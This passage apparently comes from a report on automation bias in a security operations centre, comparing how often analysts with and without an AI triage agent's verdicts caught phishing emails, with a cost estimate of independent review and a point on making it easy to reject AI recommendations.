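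| Emails | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called them harmless | Missed 46% | Missed 17% |
| Harmless, and the agent said so | Judged 86% correctly | Judged 65% correctly |
| Harmless, but the agent called them malicious | Misjudged 54% | Misjudged 48% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so the analysts don't seem to have accepted every verdict automatically. The verdicts influenced them mainly when the agent marked an email harmless. The order of the emails may explain some of the effect, because the analysts who saw the verdicts always got the emails marked malicious first.

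It was reasonable for the analysts to trust the agent. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they received, but knowing this did not help them find the incorrect ones.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts without the agent caught 83% of the attacks it had mislabeled. A rough calculation shows what an independent check might gain and cost. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It will call 880 emails harmless, including 24 attacks. At the rates in the trial, people reviewing those 880 would get these results:

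| Reviewers | Attacks caught (of 24) | Harmless emails flagged (of 856) |
|---|---|---|
| See the agent's verdict | 13 | About 120 |
| Don't see it | 20 | About 300 |

Hiding the verdict would catch seven more attacks but produce about 180 more false alarms. The extra false alarms might be excessive for ordinary phishing but acceptable for emails sent to people who can move money.

Analysts' authority also depends on how easily they can disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Elastic's analysts can accept a verdict with one button. A SOC that wants its analysts to keep real authority should make it just as easy to reject a recommendation.
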